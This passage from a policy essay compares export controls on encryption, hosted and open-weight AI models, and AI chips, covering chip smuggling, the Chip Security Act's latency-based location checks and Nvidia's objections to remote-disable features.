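The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening these rules narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI. They cite OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, and cheap models can be popular without being the best. They also do not show how well Chinese companies would have done with unlimited American chips.

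Smuggling makes the effect of the rules even harder to judge. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that the systems weigh nearly two tons. On 3 December 2026 a senator asked him whether Nvidia chips had illegally reached China. *Jensen Huang Says Quiet Part Out Loud* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he answered that his company had taken a couple of years to realise that its goal was to comply fully with export law. He gave no count of smuggled chips in that answer, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence. CBS has reported that Commerce Department investigators took cases to the FBI because of interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Lutnick denied interfering.

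Some lawmakers want the chips themselves to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, called for advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they were exported, and required exporters to report any that turned up in the wrong place. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, can't answer a server in Singapore in under 25 milliseconds. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore never answers faster than that, there is reason to investigate. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so that another computer in Singapore couldn't answer for it.

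Others have proposed a way to disable chips remotely. Nvidia objected in August 2025 that such built-in controls would repeat the mistake of the Clipper chip by giving hackers a way in. Supporters of location checks reply that these don't require a kill switch. Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman who backed the checks, said much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

The Clipper comparison is much stronger for remote disabling than for location checks. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed its owner's calls. A thief who stole an AI chip's location key could lie about where the chip was, which would help smugglers but wouldn't expose the owner's data. Somebody who gained control of a disabling system might shut down a hospital's computers or an entire data centre, which is closer to the Greek wiretapping case.

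Nvidia's position is also partly supported by the commercial argument from the 1990s, that controls on American products drive foreign customers to competitors. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. A built-in control would give Beijing another reason to do so. But the argument is weaker for chips than it was for encryption, because customers who rejected American encryption could buy an equally strong product from a German firm, while a Chinese laboratory that turns down an H200 has to use a worse chip.

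### Four technologies compared

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the closest parallel to PGP. Just Security observed of China's Kimi K3 that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measurements that put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

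| | How easily can people copy it? | Who holds it? | How soon can rivals supply it? | Whom could a built-in control harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Anyone can copy it almost for free | Every user | Foreign firms already sold it in the 1990s | Every user whose messages a thief or a government could then read |
| Hosted model | Someone must steal the weights or imitate the model through distillation | The company that runs it | Within months, on some 2026 estimates | Customers who suddenly lose access, including security teams |
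| Open-weight model | Anyone can copy the file, but running a large model takes a lot of computing power | Everyone who has downloaded it | Chinese companies already do | Mainly users who leave the control in place, since others can try to remove it |
| AI chip | Making one takes an advanced factory, though smugglers can move finished chips | Whoever owns or runs the data centre | Chinese firms sell chips, but weaker ones than the H200 | Owners, if a thief learns where their chips are or can switch them off |

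A company can lose control of a model it hosts. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, a letter to the company will no longer switch the model off. A model's discoveries can spread even more easily. The NSA can ask Anthropic to stop its models from looking for flaws in a cipher, but a flaw the models have already found might take only a few pages to describe, and anyone who reads those pages can pass them on.
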